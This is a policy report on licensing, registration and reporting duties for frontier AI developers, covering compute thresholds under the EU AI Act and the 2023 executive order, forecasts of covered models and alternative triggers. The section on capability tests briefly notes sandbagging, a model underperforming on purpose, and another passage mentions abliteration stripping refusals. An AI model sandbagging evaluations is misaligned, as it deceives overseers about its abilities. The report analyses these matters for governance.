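# Licensing or Registering Frontier AI Developers: Compute Thresholds and the Defense Production Act Reporting Duty

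## Reporting, registration and licensing: the terms and where the proposal came from

Licensing and registration are two ways for a government to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Under a licensing law, a developer needs official permission to train or release such a model. Under a registration law, it must put itself on an official list. A reporting duty is less demanding than either, because the developer only has to send certain information to an authority and doesn't need anyone's permission. The United States had a federal reporting duty from 2023 to 2025, but it has never had a statute that requires a license.

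Many of these regimes use the size of a training run to decide who must comply, so this account begins by explaining what a training run is.

### How a frontier model is trained

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed series of multiplications and additions that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The weights start out random. The developer's computers run text through the model, measure the error in each prediction, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of words. Later training, on examples of good answers and on tasks that a person or a program can grade, turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer ends up with a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, which is why the security of that file comes up often in this report.

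Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a single chip would need some 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, while a cluster of 25,000 would need about four months. That is roughly 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at a rental price of two dollars an hour, before salaries, data and the many trial runs that precede the main one. Newer chips do the same arithmetic more cheaply, but the leading developers have put the savings into larger runs.

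Few companies can pay for a frontier training run, and those that can must plan it well ahead. This is convenient for a regulator, because a high compute threshold covers only a handful of rich firms, exempts university laboratories and most start-ups, and depends on a number that the developer can estimate before the run begins.

### Five levels of oversight

People use "licensing" loosely, for powers that differ a good deal in strength. The table sorts these powers from weakest to strongest, by what an official can do about a developer whose conduct or answers are unsatisfactory.

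| Level | What the developer must do | What a dissatisfied official can do |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Send the authority specified information | Ask for more, warn others, penalize a missing or false report |
| Registration | Enter itself on an official list and keep the entry current | Penalize a missing or false entry, but not keep the developer off the list |
| Revocable registration | The same | Suspend or cancel the entry, after which the developer may not operate |
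| Developer's license | Obtain permission before it operates | Refuse permission, attach conditions, suspend or withdraw it |
| Preclearance | Obtain approval for each model or release | Hold back that model, while the developer carries on with its others |

The American food trade lives under all five at once, and shows how they work in practice.

Food manufacturers, for example, have a reporting duty under the U.S. Code. A manufacturer that discovers a reasonable probability that something it made will cause serious illness or death must report this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 24 hours. It must also investigate the cause if the contamination may have begun on its own premises. The only exception is for a firm that caused the problem, caught it before the food left its hands, and corrected or destroyed the food. After a report, the FDA can make the firm notify its supplier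 and customers, and can issue a public alert. The reporting section doesn't empower the FDA to close the factory, so that power must come from elsewhere in the law.

Registration of food facilities began in 2002, when Congress told the FDA to keep a list of those that make, pack or store food for Americans. The owner submits a name, an address, the trade names in use and, where the FDA thinks it necessary, the general kinds of food. The FDA must acknowledge the entry and assign a number. It can't refuse, because the same section of the U.S. Code denies it any power to require "an application, review, or licensing process" for registration. Even a dirty factory gets a number if it fills in the form correctly. The list is useful because inspectors can see where to go.

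In 2011 Congress turned this into a revocable registration. The FDA may now suspend a facility's registration if food from it has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and if the facility either caused the danger or handled the food when it knew, or had reason to know, of the danger. During a suspension nobody may bring food from that facility into American commerce, so for most businesses the order amounts to closure. As safeguards, only the head of the agency can sign the order, and the owner can have a hearing within two business days. If the suspension stands, the owner must submit a plan of correction, which the FDA has 14 days to review. The ban on "review" then no longer applies, and the facility has to satisfy the agency much as a license applicant would. The FDA has rarely used this power. Its first suspension, in November 2012, was of Sunland, a maker of peanut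 products suspected of spreading salmonella, and nearly seven years later the total was six, according to Food Logistics' *FDA Has Suspended 6 Facility Registrations Under FSMA*. The low count may mean that the threat of suspension is enough to make firms comply, or that the agency is reluctant to use such a severe power.

Restaurants are exempt from the federal list and instead need a license, usually called a permit. The Washington Administrative Code's *Requirement—Prerequisite for operation* bars anyone in Washington State from running a food establishment without a valid one. In Virginia, an official who finds a "substantial and imminent threat to the public health" can suspend the permit immediately, and the Virginia Administrative Code's *Summary suspension of a permit* requires the holder to stop serving food at once. The result resembles the suspension of a factory's registration,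 but a restaurant needs an official's approval before it can open, while a factory may operate until an official makes a case against it. If the agency is overworked, a new restaurant therefore has to wait to open, while a registered factory keeps running.

A permit covers the restaurant and not each dish, so the cook can change the menu without asking anyone. Food additives, by contrast, require preclearance. A manufacturer must petition the FDA with evidence that a new additive is safe in the intended foods and at the intended levels, and it may not sell food containing the additive until the agency has authorized it. A new use of an old additive needs a new petition. There is a large exception for substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, which need no approval. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016) made it voluntary for a company even to notify the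 agency that it was relying on the exception. How much a preclearance rule controls therefore depends heavily on who decides what is exempt.

### When a duty applies

How much power the official has is a separate question from when the official may use it. A duty on an AI developer can apply before training, after training, before internal use or before public release.

Before training there is no model to test, so an official can examine only a plan, which covers the size of the run, its location and the protection around the weights. But the developer has not yet spent its money, and there are no weights to steal. Once training ends, testers can measure what the model does and red-team it, which means making structured attempts to bring out dangerous abilities or behavior. Internal use begins when the company's own staff or automated agents put the model to work on tasks such as writing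 code or doing research. Outsiders do not see this use, and a duty that starts at public release does not cover it. Release is the last of the four points. A company can withdraw a model later if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

Months can separate these points. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that the company had spent well over six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and its release (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that period. Some proposals would apply even earlier. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King wanted federal oversight of hardware as well as of development and deployment, in a plan that Senator Reed's office put out for comment (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

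Any regime combines a level with one or more of these points. For example, a company might have to file a report before training a model and get preclearance before releasing it. From the start, much of the confusion in the debate has come from people using the word "license" to mean different combinations.

### How licensing entered the debate in 2023

Altman brought the idea to Congress on May 16, 2023, when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham later said that nuclear power plants need a license from a commission and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this."

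The most specific version came when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make. As Hendrix recorded it, Altman wanted Congress to set up an agency with the power to license every project beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke those licenses. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. In the terms used here, this combines a developer's license with preclearance of each model, which is close to the strongest form of oversight. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cope with so vast a technology, Altman answered that he meant his proposal for future systems, not existing ones. It would cover systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

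Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold should fall. Altman said the amount of compute would be the easiest test, though he was not sure it was the best. He added that a compute threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by capability, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He also wanted small companies, researchers and open-source projects to be exempt from licensing.

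The hearing produced less agreement than the exchange with Graham suggests, because the other two witnesses favored different approaches. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, took the FDA as a model. A developer would have to make a safety case, meaning an argument that the benefits of its product outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it before the product went to "a hundred million people." Marcus called the outcome a license, but he was describing product review, which is closer to the additive petition than to the restaurant permit. He also wanted an agency that could recall a product after its release. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought that the law should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and saw no need for a new agency. When Graham pressed her on whether a company should need a license to produce one of these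 tools, she answered, "some of them potentially, yes."

Four months later the subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, turned the idea into an outline for a law. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), from Blumenthal's office, dates the announcement to the week of September 1 to 8, and Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) dates it to September 8. Blumenthal's office published the framework as a one-page summary. Its first heading calls for a "licensing regime" under an independent oversight body, but the sentence beneath it calls for companies to "register" with that body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, companies would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment,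 data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants.

The senators probably did mean a license, since auditing applicants makes sense only if the body can turn them down. But their outline has no compute threshold and no rule on when the body may refuse or withdraw a license. At a hearing on September 12, Blumenthal spoke of a licensing regime for companies in "high-risk AI development" and hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Academic writers were making a fuller case for licensing in the same months, but Congress passed no such law. A later bill from the same two senators, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead require advanced AI developers to submit their systems for testing before deployment and penalize those who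 do not, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

President Biden acted before Congress could, but he required only reporting, the weakest of the five levels. Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the largest models report on their training plans, their security and their red-team results. It used the kind of compute threshold Altman had called easy, set at 10^26 operations until the Secretary chose another. The duty covered planned training runs as well as current ones, but the section that created it has no approval step, so a developer that had filed its report could go ahead even if officials had concerns.

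President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. That May, Altman testified in Congress for the first time in two years, at a Senate hearing about winning the AI race with China. Fortune (2025) reported that this time he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down. That position doesn't rule out a well-designed license, but it falls well short of requesting one.

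## Counting training compute and setting a threshold

A compute threshold works only if a developer can tell which side of it a model falls on. Developers calculate training compute either from the model's design or from the hardware that trains it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for each method and rules on what to count. The Commission needed them because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on the providers of models that pose such risk. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

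### Two formulas

The first method needs two numbers. One is the count of parameters, another name for the model's weights. The other is the count of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the formula:

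operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well short of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

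This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models send each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations with the larger parameter count and 3.3 × 10^24 with the smaller. The smaller figure is correct because it reflects the arithmetic the chips actually did, and it puts the model below 10^25.

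The second method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. A developer running 100,000 chips at 40% utilization, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a training run would pass 10^25 operations in just under three days and reach 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

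Utilization is the hardest of these inputs to determine. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training separately, using utilization figures measured on a smaller model, which ran as high as 85% in one stage. The total for the largest model was 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about 2.2 times what a 30% assumption throughout would have given. The paper calls the 30% assumption "conservative", but it would be lenient for a company close to a threshold because it produces the lower total. Engineers also use "utilization" to mean either the share of peak arithmetic that a chip performs or the share of time that it is busy, which is usually higher. The guidelines ask for the average percentage of utilization without specifying which meaning applies.

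A provider may use any method that, in its best judgment, is accurate to within 30%, but it must document its assumptions. A careful company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that used slightly more than 10^25. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as more precise 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can reach the threshold in about half the time.

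### What goes into the total

Both formulas describe a single training run, but a finished model usually takes many. Two companies could build identical models and report different numbers if one left out the later stages of training. The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the guidelines settle most of the unclear cases.

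| Compute spent on | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Yes, as it changes the weights |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the models that a developer merges into one | Yes, for all of them |
| Training a larger model from which this one is distilled | No |
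| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten.

The guidelines' annex on compute has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The compute used to adjust the weights clearly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts should count too, since the model can't learn without them, but the compute used to train a separate grading model does not.

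A company that uses distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can leave the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's total, even if the larger model took 10^26 operations to train. If the larger model generated private training data for the smaller one, the company must count the compute used to generate that data, but this is usually a small fraction of the compute used to train the larger model.

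The treatment of failed runs is less clear. The Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer discards, but it does not address a main training run that crashes halfway. Under the general rule, steps before the last saved copy of the weights should count, because the finished model builds on them, and steps lost after it should not. A developer using the hardware formula would have to subtract the lost steps, since its chips were working at the time. It would also have to subtract calculations that chips repeat to save memory, which the Commission excludes too.

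The total can keep growing after release because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations can therefore cross the threshold through later updates.

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company may therefore become a provider with much less compute if it modifies a model whose training compute is undisclosed and can't be estimated than if it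 modifies Llama.

The Commission accepts that few modifications reach a third today, and says the rule is meant for the future. The rule is also a poor guide to changes in risk. *Thomson* includes a trial of abliteration, an edit that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. The trial used eight chips for 15 minutes, or about 5 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the European threshold.

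### Why regulators count compute

The Commission prefers training compute to model size or the amount of training data because compute combines both in one number. Test scores are a better measure of what a model can do, but they aren't available in time for a rule that applies before training. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the total will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations.

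A large run is also hard to hide. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, and the chip seller, the electricity company and often a cloud provider will have records of the cluster. Even the lower European threshold of 10^25 operations excludes small developers. Reaching it costs about $14 million in chip time at the rental price used earlier, and the largest model in the *Thomson* family used only a twentieth as much compute.

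Training compute and capability are correlated, but only loosely. For models whose developers disclose little, Epoch AI estimates training compute by working backwards from benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly close for a quantity that varies a thousandfold between models. But Epoch had to calibrate the method on models of similar efficiency, and it left out "reasoning" models, which use extra compute while they answer. Its result therefore supports comparing models of the same generation and type, but is much weaker evidence for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

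Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, conclude that a compute threshold should be a first filter. They think compute is better than the alternatives for identifying models that deserve a closer look, because it tends to rise with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. But two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in the harm they could do, so officials can't tell from compute alone what precautions either one needs. Heim and Koessler would therefore have the threshold trigger notification and further scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments. The results would then help decide what the developer must do to reduce the risk.

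This argument is stronger for reporting than for licensing. If a company that passes the threshold only has to submit forms and test results, the developer of a harmless model above the line has little extra work to do, so the regulator can set the line low. If the company must instead wait for permission, every harmless model above the line is delayed. A licensing authority that used compute to decide who must apply would still need some other basis for refusing an application.

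European law partly follows the filter approach. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs. The Commission also uses 10^23 operations as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, but it considers what the model can do as well. It would not treat a model trained with 10^24 operations as general-purpose if the model could only transcribe speech.

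The Commission chose that 10^23 figure after estimating the training compute of eight widely used models, most of them with between one and four billion parameters. The totals ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The Commission had proposed a different value in its consultation, but changed it after dropping several models that academic groups and nonprofits had trained purely for research. The threshold reflects how much compute developers of a certain kind of model were using in 2025. It doesn't mark a point at which models become dangerous, and nobody has shown that they become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 either.

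### How many models are above each line

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate, so more than two may have exceeded 10^26. Epoch listed another 22 models that it could not confidently place below 10^25.

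The 33 models came from 12 developers, so a license threshold of 10^25 would have applied to about a dozen companies worldwide, and a threshold of 10^26 to perhaps two or three. No model that Epoch knew of had passed 10^26 before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order that used that threshold. But the order covered training runs in progress, so the duty to report could apply before a developer released any such model.

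Outsiders' estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI describes even the "confident" records in its wider database as accurate only to within a factor of three. A developer working to the Commission's 30% margin would give officials a much more accurate figure, which is a practical argument for a reporting duty even when a company already discusses its models publicly.

Both counts were likely to rise quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast them in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that, to training models for release. They then divided this amount among large and small models in the proportions developers had used from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their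 median results, followed in brackets by the range that contained 90% of the runs.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, so it can test the forecast only at the midpoint of its first year. The forecast rises from 23 models to 45 over that year, which gives 34 at the midpoint, one more than Epoch counted. Above 10^26 FLOP, the forecast gives three or four models at the midpoint, and Epoch counted two. Grok 4, which Epoch estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, became the third that July. The forecast was therefore close at 10^25 and perhaps slightly high at 10^26.

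This is a weak test because Kumar and Manning published in April 2025, when Epoch's count already stood at about 30, and they built their forecast on Epoch's database. They also report that their ranges contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data that included those years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projects a similar number, about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. It relies on the same data, so the agreement adds only a little confidence.

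A plausible reason for the slower start at 10^26 is that the big AI companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find better ways of training before they committed to very large runs, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Under the Commission's rules, experiments that only teach the staff something don't count toward the total. A developer can therefore spend more on research and get a better model without raising the number it reports.

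Neither forecast gives the number of models a particular law would cover, because some of the models will never go on sale in Europe or the United States, and some companies will become providers by modifying a model the forecasts have already counted. The trend still matters for choosing between the two thresholds. On Kumar and Manning's medians, the lower threshold covers six times as many models as the higher one at the end of 2025, but only twice as many at the end of 2028. They also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

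## What compute thresholds miss, and the other triggers proposed

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability over time, because developers get more out of each operation every year. They have also moved part of their effort to stages that a count of training compute covers badly or not at all.

### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic progress is the usual name for reaching a given ability with less training compute, though better data may account for much of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, on which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the difficulty of the test. They then modelled capability as:

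C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and b was found to rise by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To hold capability (C) constant as b rises, F has to fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The weak point is the estimate of k, because one generation of Llama gives a much lower value than the other two. The range for the annual factor runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

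Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That estimate includes post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, the initial training on text.

If an ability requires 10^26 operations today, the rented chip time costs about $140 million. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. If rental prices follow, the cost of that compute will fall by a factor of 2.2 in two years. Better methods will reduce the cost further.

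| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end) | 2.5 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.8 million |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^24 | $630,000 |
| 50 times (high end) | 4 × 10^22 | $25,000 |

In every row the model falls below 10^26, and in all but the top one it also falls below the European threshold of 10^25.

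The bottom row is the least reliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer. That switch saves much more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a developer with a small budget may not get the full saving. But some developers clearly get a large one. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, a start-up, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the operations, for about $500,000. The run used about half the pretraining compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, which puts it near 1.6 × 10^23 operations. Magic then used ten times as much compute, still well short of 10^25 operations, to train a model that predicted text better than any publicly available open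 base model.

The newest frontier models are still above the compute threshold. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest runs above 10^26 operations. The threshold misses later models that match last year's abilities with less compute. This may not concern an official who mainly wants early warning of new abilities, but it matters a lot if the worry is a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because that ability is no less dangerous when other companies already offer it.

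### Ability from outside the main training run

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such models tend to do better the longer they run on a question. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), points out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini scores 2.16 and GPT-4.5, a much larger OpenAI model without this training, scores 2.09.

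*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the newer GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

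A law can count reinforcement learning, and the European Commission's general rule does. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, since later training usually added about 1% to the total. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of training compute and expected the share to grow. Even a full count understates the effect of post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, which would let a model trained with 10^25 operations perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26.

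Inference, the computation a model performs when it is used, is harder to bring under a threshold. The customer decides how long the model works on a problem, and whether a duty tied to training applies is settled before then. A customer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and the whole system stays below the threshold if each model does.

The most direct way to stay under a threshold is distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The Commission's rules don't count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. When one company makes both, officials may already know about the larger model, but a rival that trains on answers bought from that model can stay below the threshold altogether.

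### More companies above the line

Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem. If the compute a dollar buys grows 49% a year, the price of a 10^26 run falls from $140 million to about $63 million in two years and $19 million in five, even if training methods don't improve. Budgets are also growing, and Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above a fixed threshold to rise by a larger amount each year. Lower prices don't make a model above the threshold any more dangerous, as Heim and Koessler note, but they extend the rules to companies less able to bear the burden of complying.

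A regulator with a single compute threshold would therefore have to lower it to keep covering models with the same abilities, but raise it to spare smaller companies. California's legislature tried to ease this conflict in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, by covering only models that used more than 10^26 operations and also cost over $100 million to train. At the prices used here, $100 million buys 0.7 × 10^26 operations now, 1.6 × 10^26 in two years and about 5 × 10^26 in five. The cost test would thus have raised the effective threshold automatically, protecting smaller companies but exempting increasingly capable models.

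### Hooker's critique and the loss record

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in July 2024. Hooker argued that nobody knows with any confidence how risk depends on compute and that the relationship is changing fast, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that this argument overlooked the purpose of a threshold. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but within months OpenAI's o1 model showed that it could be quite sudden.

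Caputo (2025) went further than the evidence allowed in seeing increasing signs that progress through pretraining was ending, with serious consequences for any regulation built on that progress. OpenAI's record fits that view up to late 2025 but contradicts it afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

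Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published a series of pretraining loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the series two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. It fitted two straight lines to loss against release date and estimated from the data where they meet. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

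This means that pretraining matters again and a trigger that ignored it would be a mistake, but it doesn't justify any particular compute threshold. A chart of loss against date doesn't show how much of the drop came from larger runs, which a threshold would catch, and how much from better methods, which it would miss. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If that explains the new rate, it may not last. Mowshowitz mentions a suspicion that the bend in the curve is an artifact of measurement, but doubts it.

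Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, so measured ability did not speed up sevenfold either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch, which is that models may differ in how well they use many tokens of output, and loss doesn't measure that difference. The safest lesson for a legislature is that the relation between a date, a training run and its result can change within a few months, faster than most governments revise a rule.

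### Loss and test scores as triggers

Pachocki wants developers to compare loss figures and use them in shared safety standards. According to Kaplan's summary of the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. The scheme is voluntary, but a law could use the same trigger, which, unlike a compute threshold, would respond to better algorithms.

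A limit on loss would miss reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that loss leaves out that stage. Lorica takes two further problems from Anthropic's response. A company at the limit would have good reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and it could spend the waiting time on better training methods. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their loss figures aren't directly comparable, and a company that chose its own test text could choose text that suited it. A related measure, effective compute, multiplies training compute by the gain from better algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it because nobody has agreed on how to measure that gain.

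Capability tests come closer than compute thresholds to measuring what officials care about. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal AI standards center define frontier models by their risky capabilities, and the US government adopted a classified cyber test in 2026. But nobody can test a model before it exists, small changes in wording can alter the results, and failing to bring out an ability doesn't prove it is absent. A developer can also choose favorable tests or train the model to do badly on the ones that count. The model itself might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring it under the law.

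A combined score from many public tests would be harder to manipulate, but it can hide a model's strength in the ability that matters. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164. A legal threshold of 165 would have covered only Astra if applied to the overall score and only Fable if applied to the software score.

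### Spending, revenue and users

Spending, another proposed trigger, is easier to audit than capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample language that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a new, well-funded company could come under the law before it trains anything. They argue that the figure would also need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

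The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law could deal with this, since banking and labor law already have tests for treating firms under common control as one. They add that evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier. How a company classifies its spending seems a harder problem. A cloud company could book chips as general infrastructure, or research as product development, and an official would need to go through its accounts to object.

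Revenue is simpler still, since companies already report it for tax. But it measures sales, and a developer can spend billions of investors' money on training before it sells anything. A developer that uses its best model only internally may earn nothing from it directly. A revenue test is therefore more useful for sparing small businesses than for identifying danger.

The number of users indicates how many people a failure would affect. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses it, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act lists the number of users among the factors for designating a model, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users. As a main trigger, the number of users comes too late, because a model has no users before release. A developer could also sell through other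 companies and count each one as a single customer. If a model's weights are published, there may be no one who can count its users.

### Regulating the company

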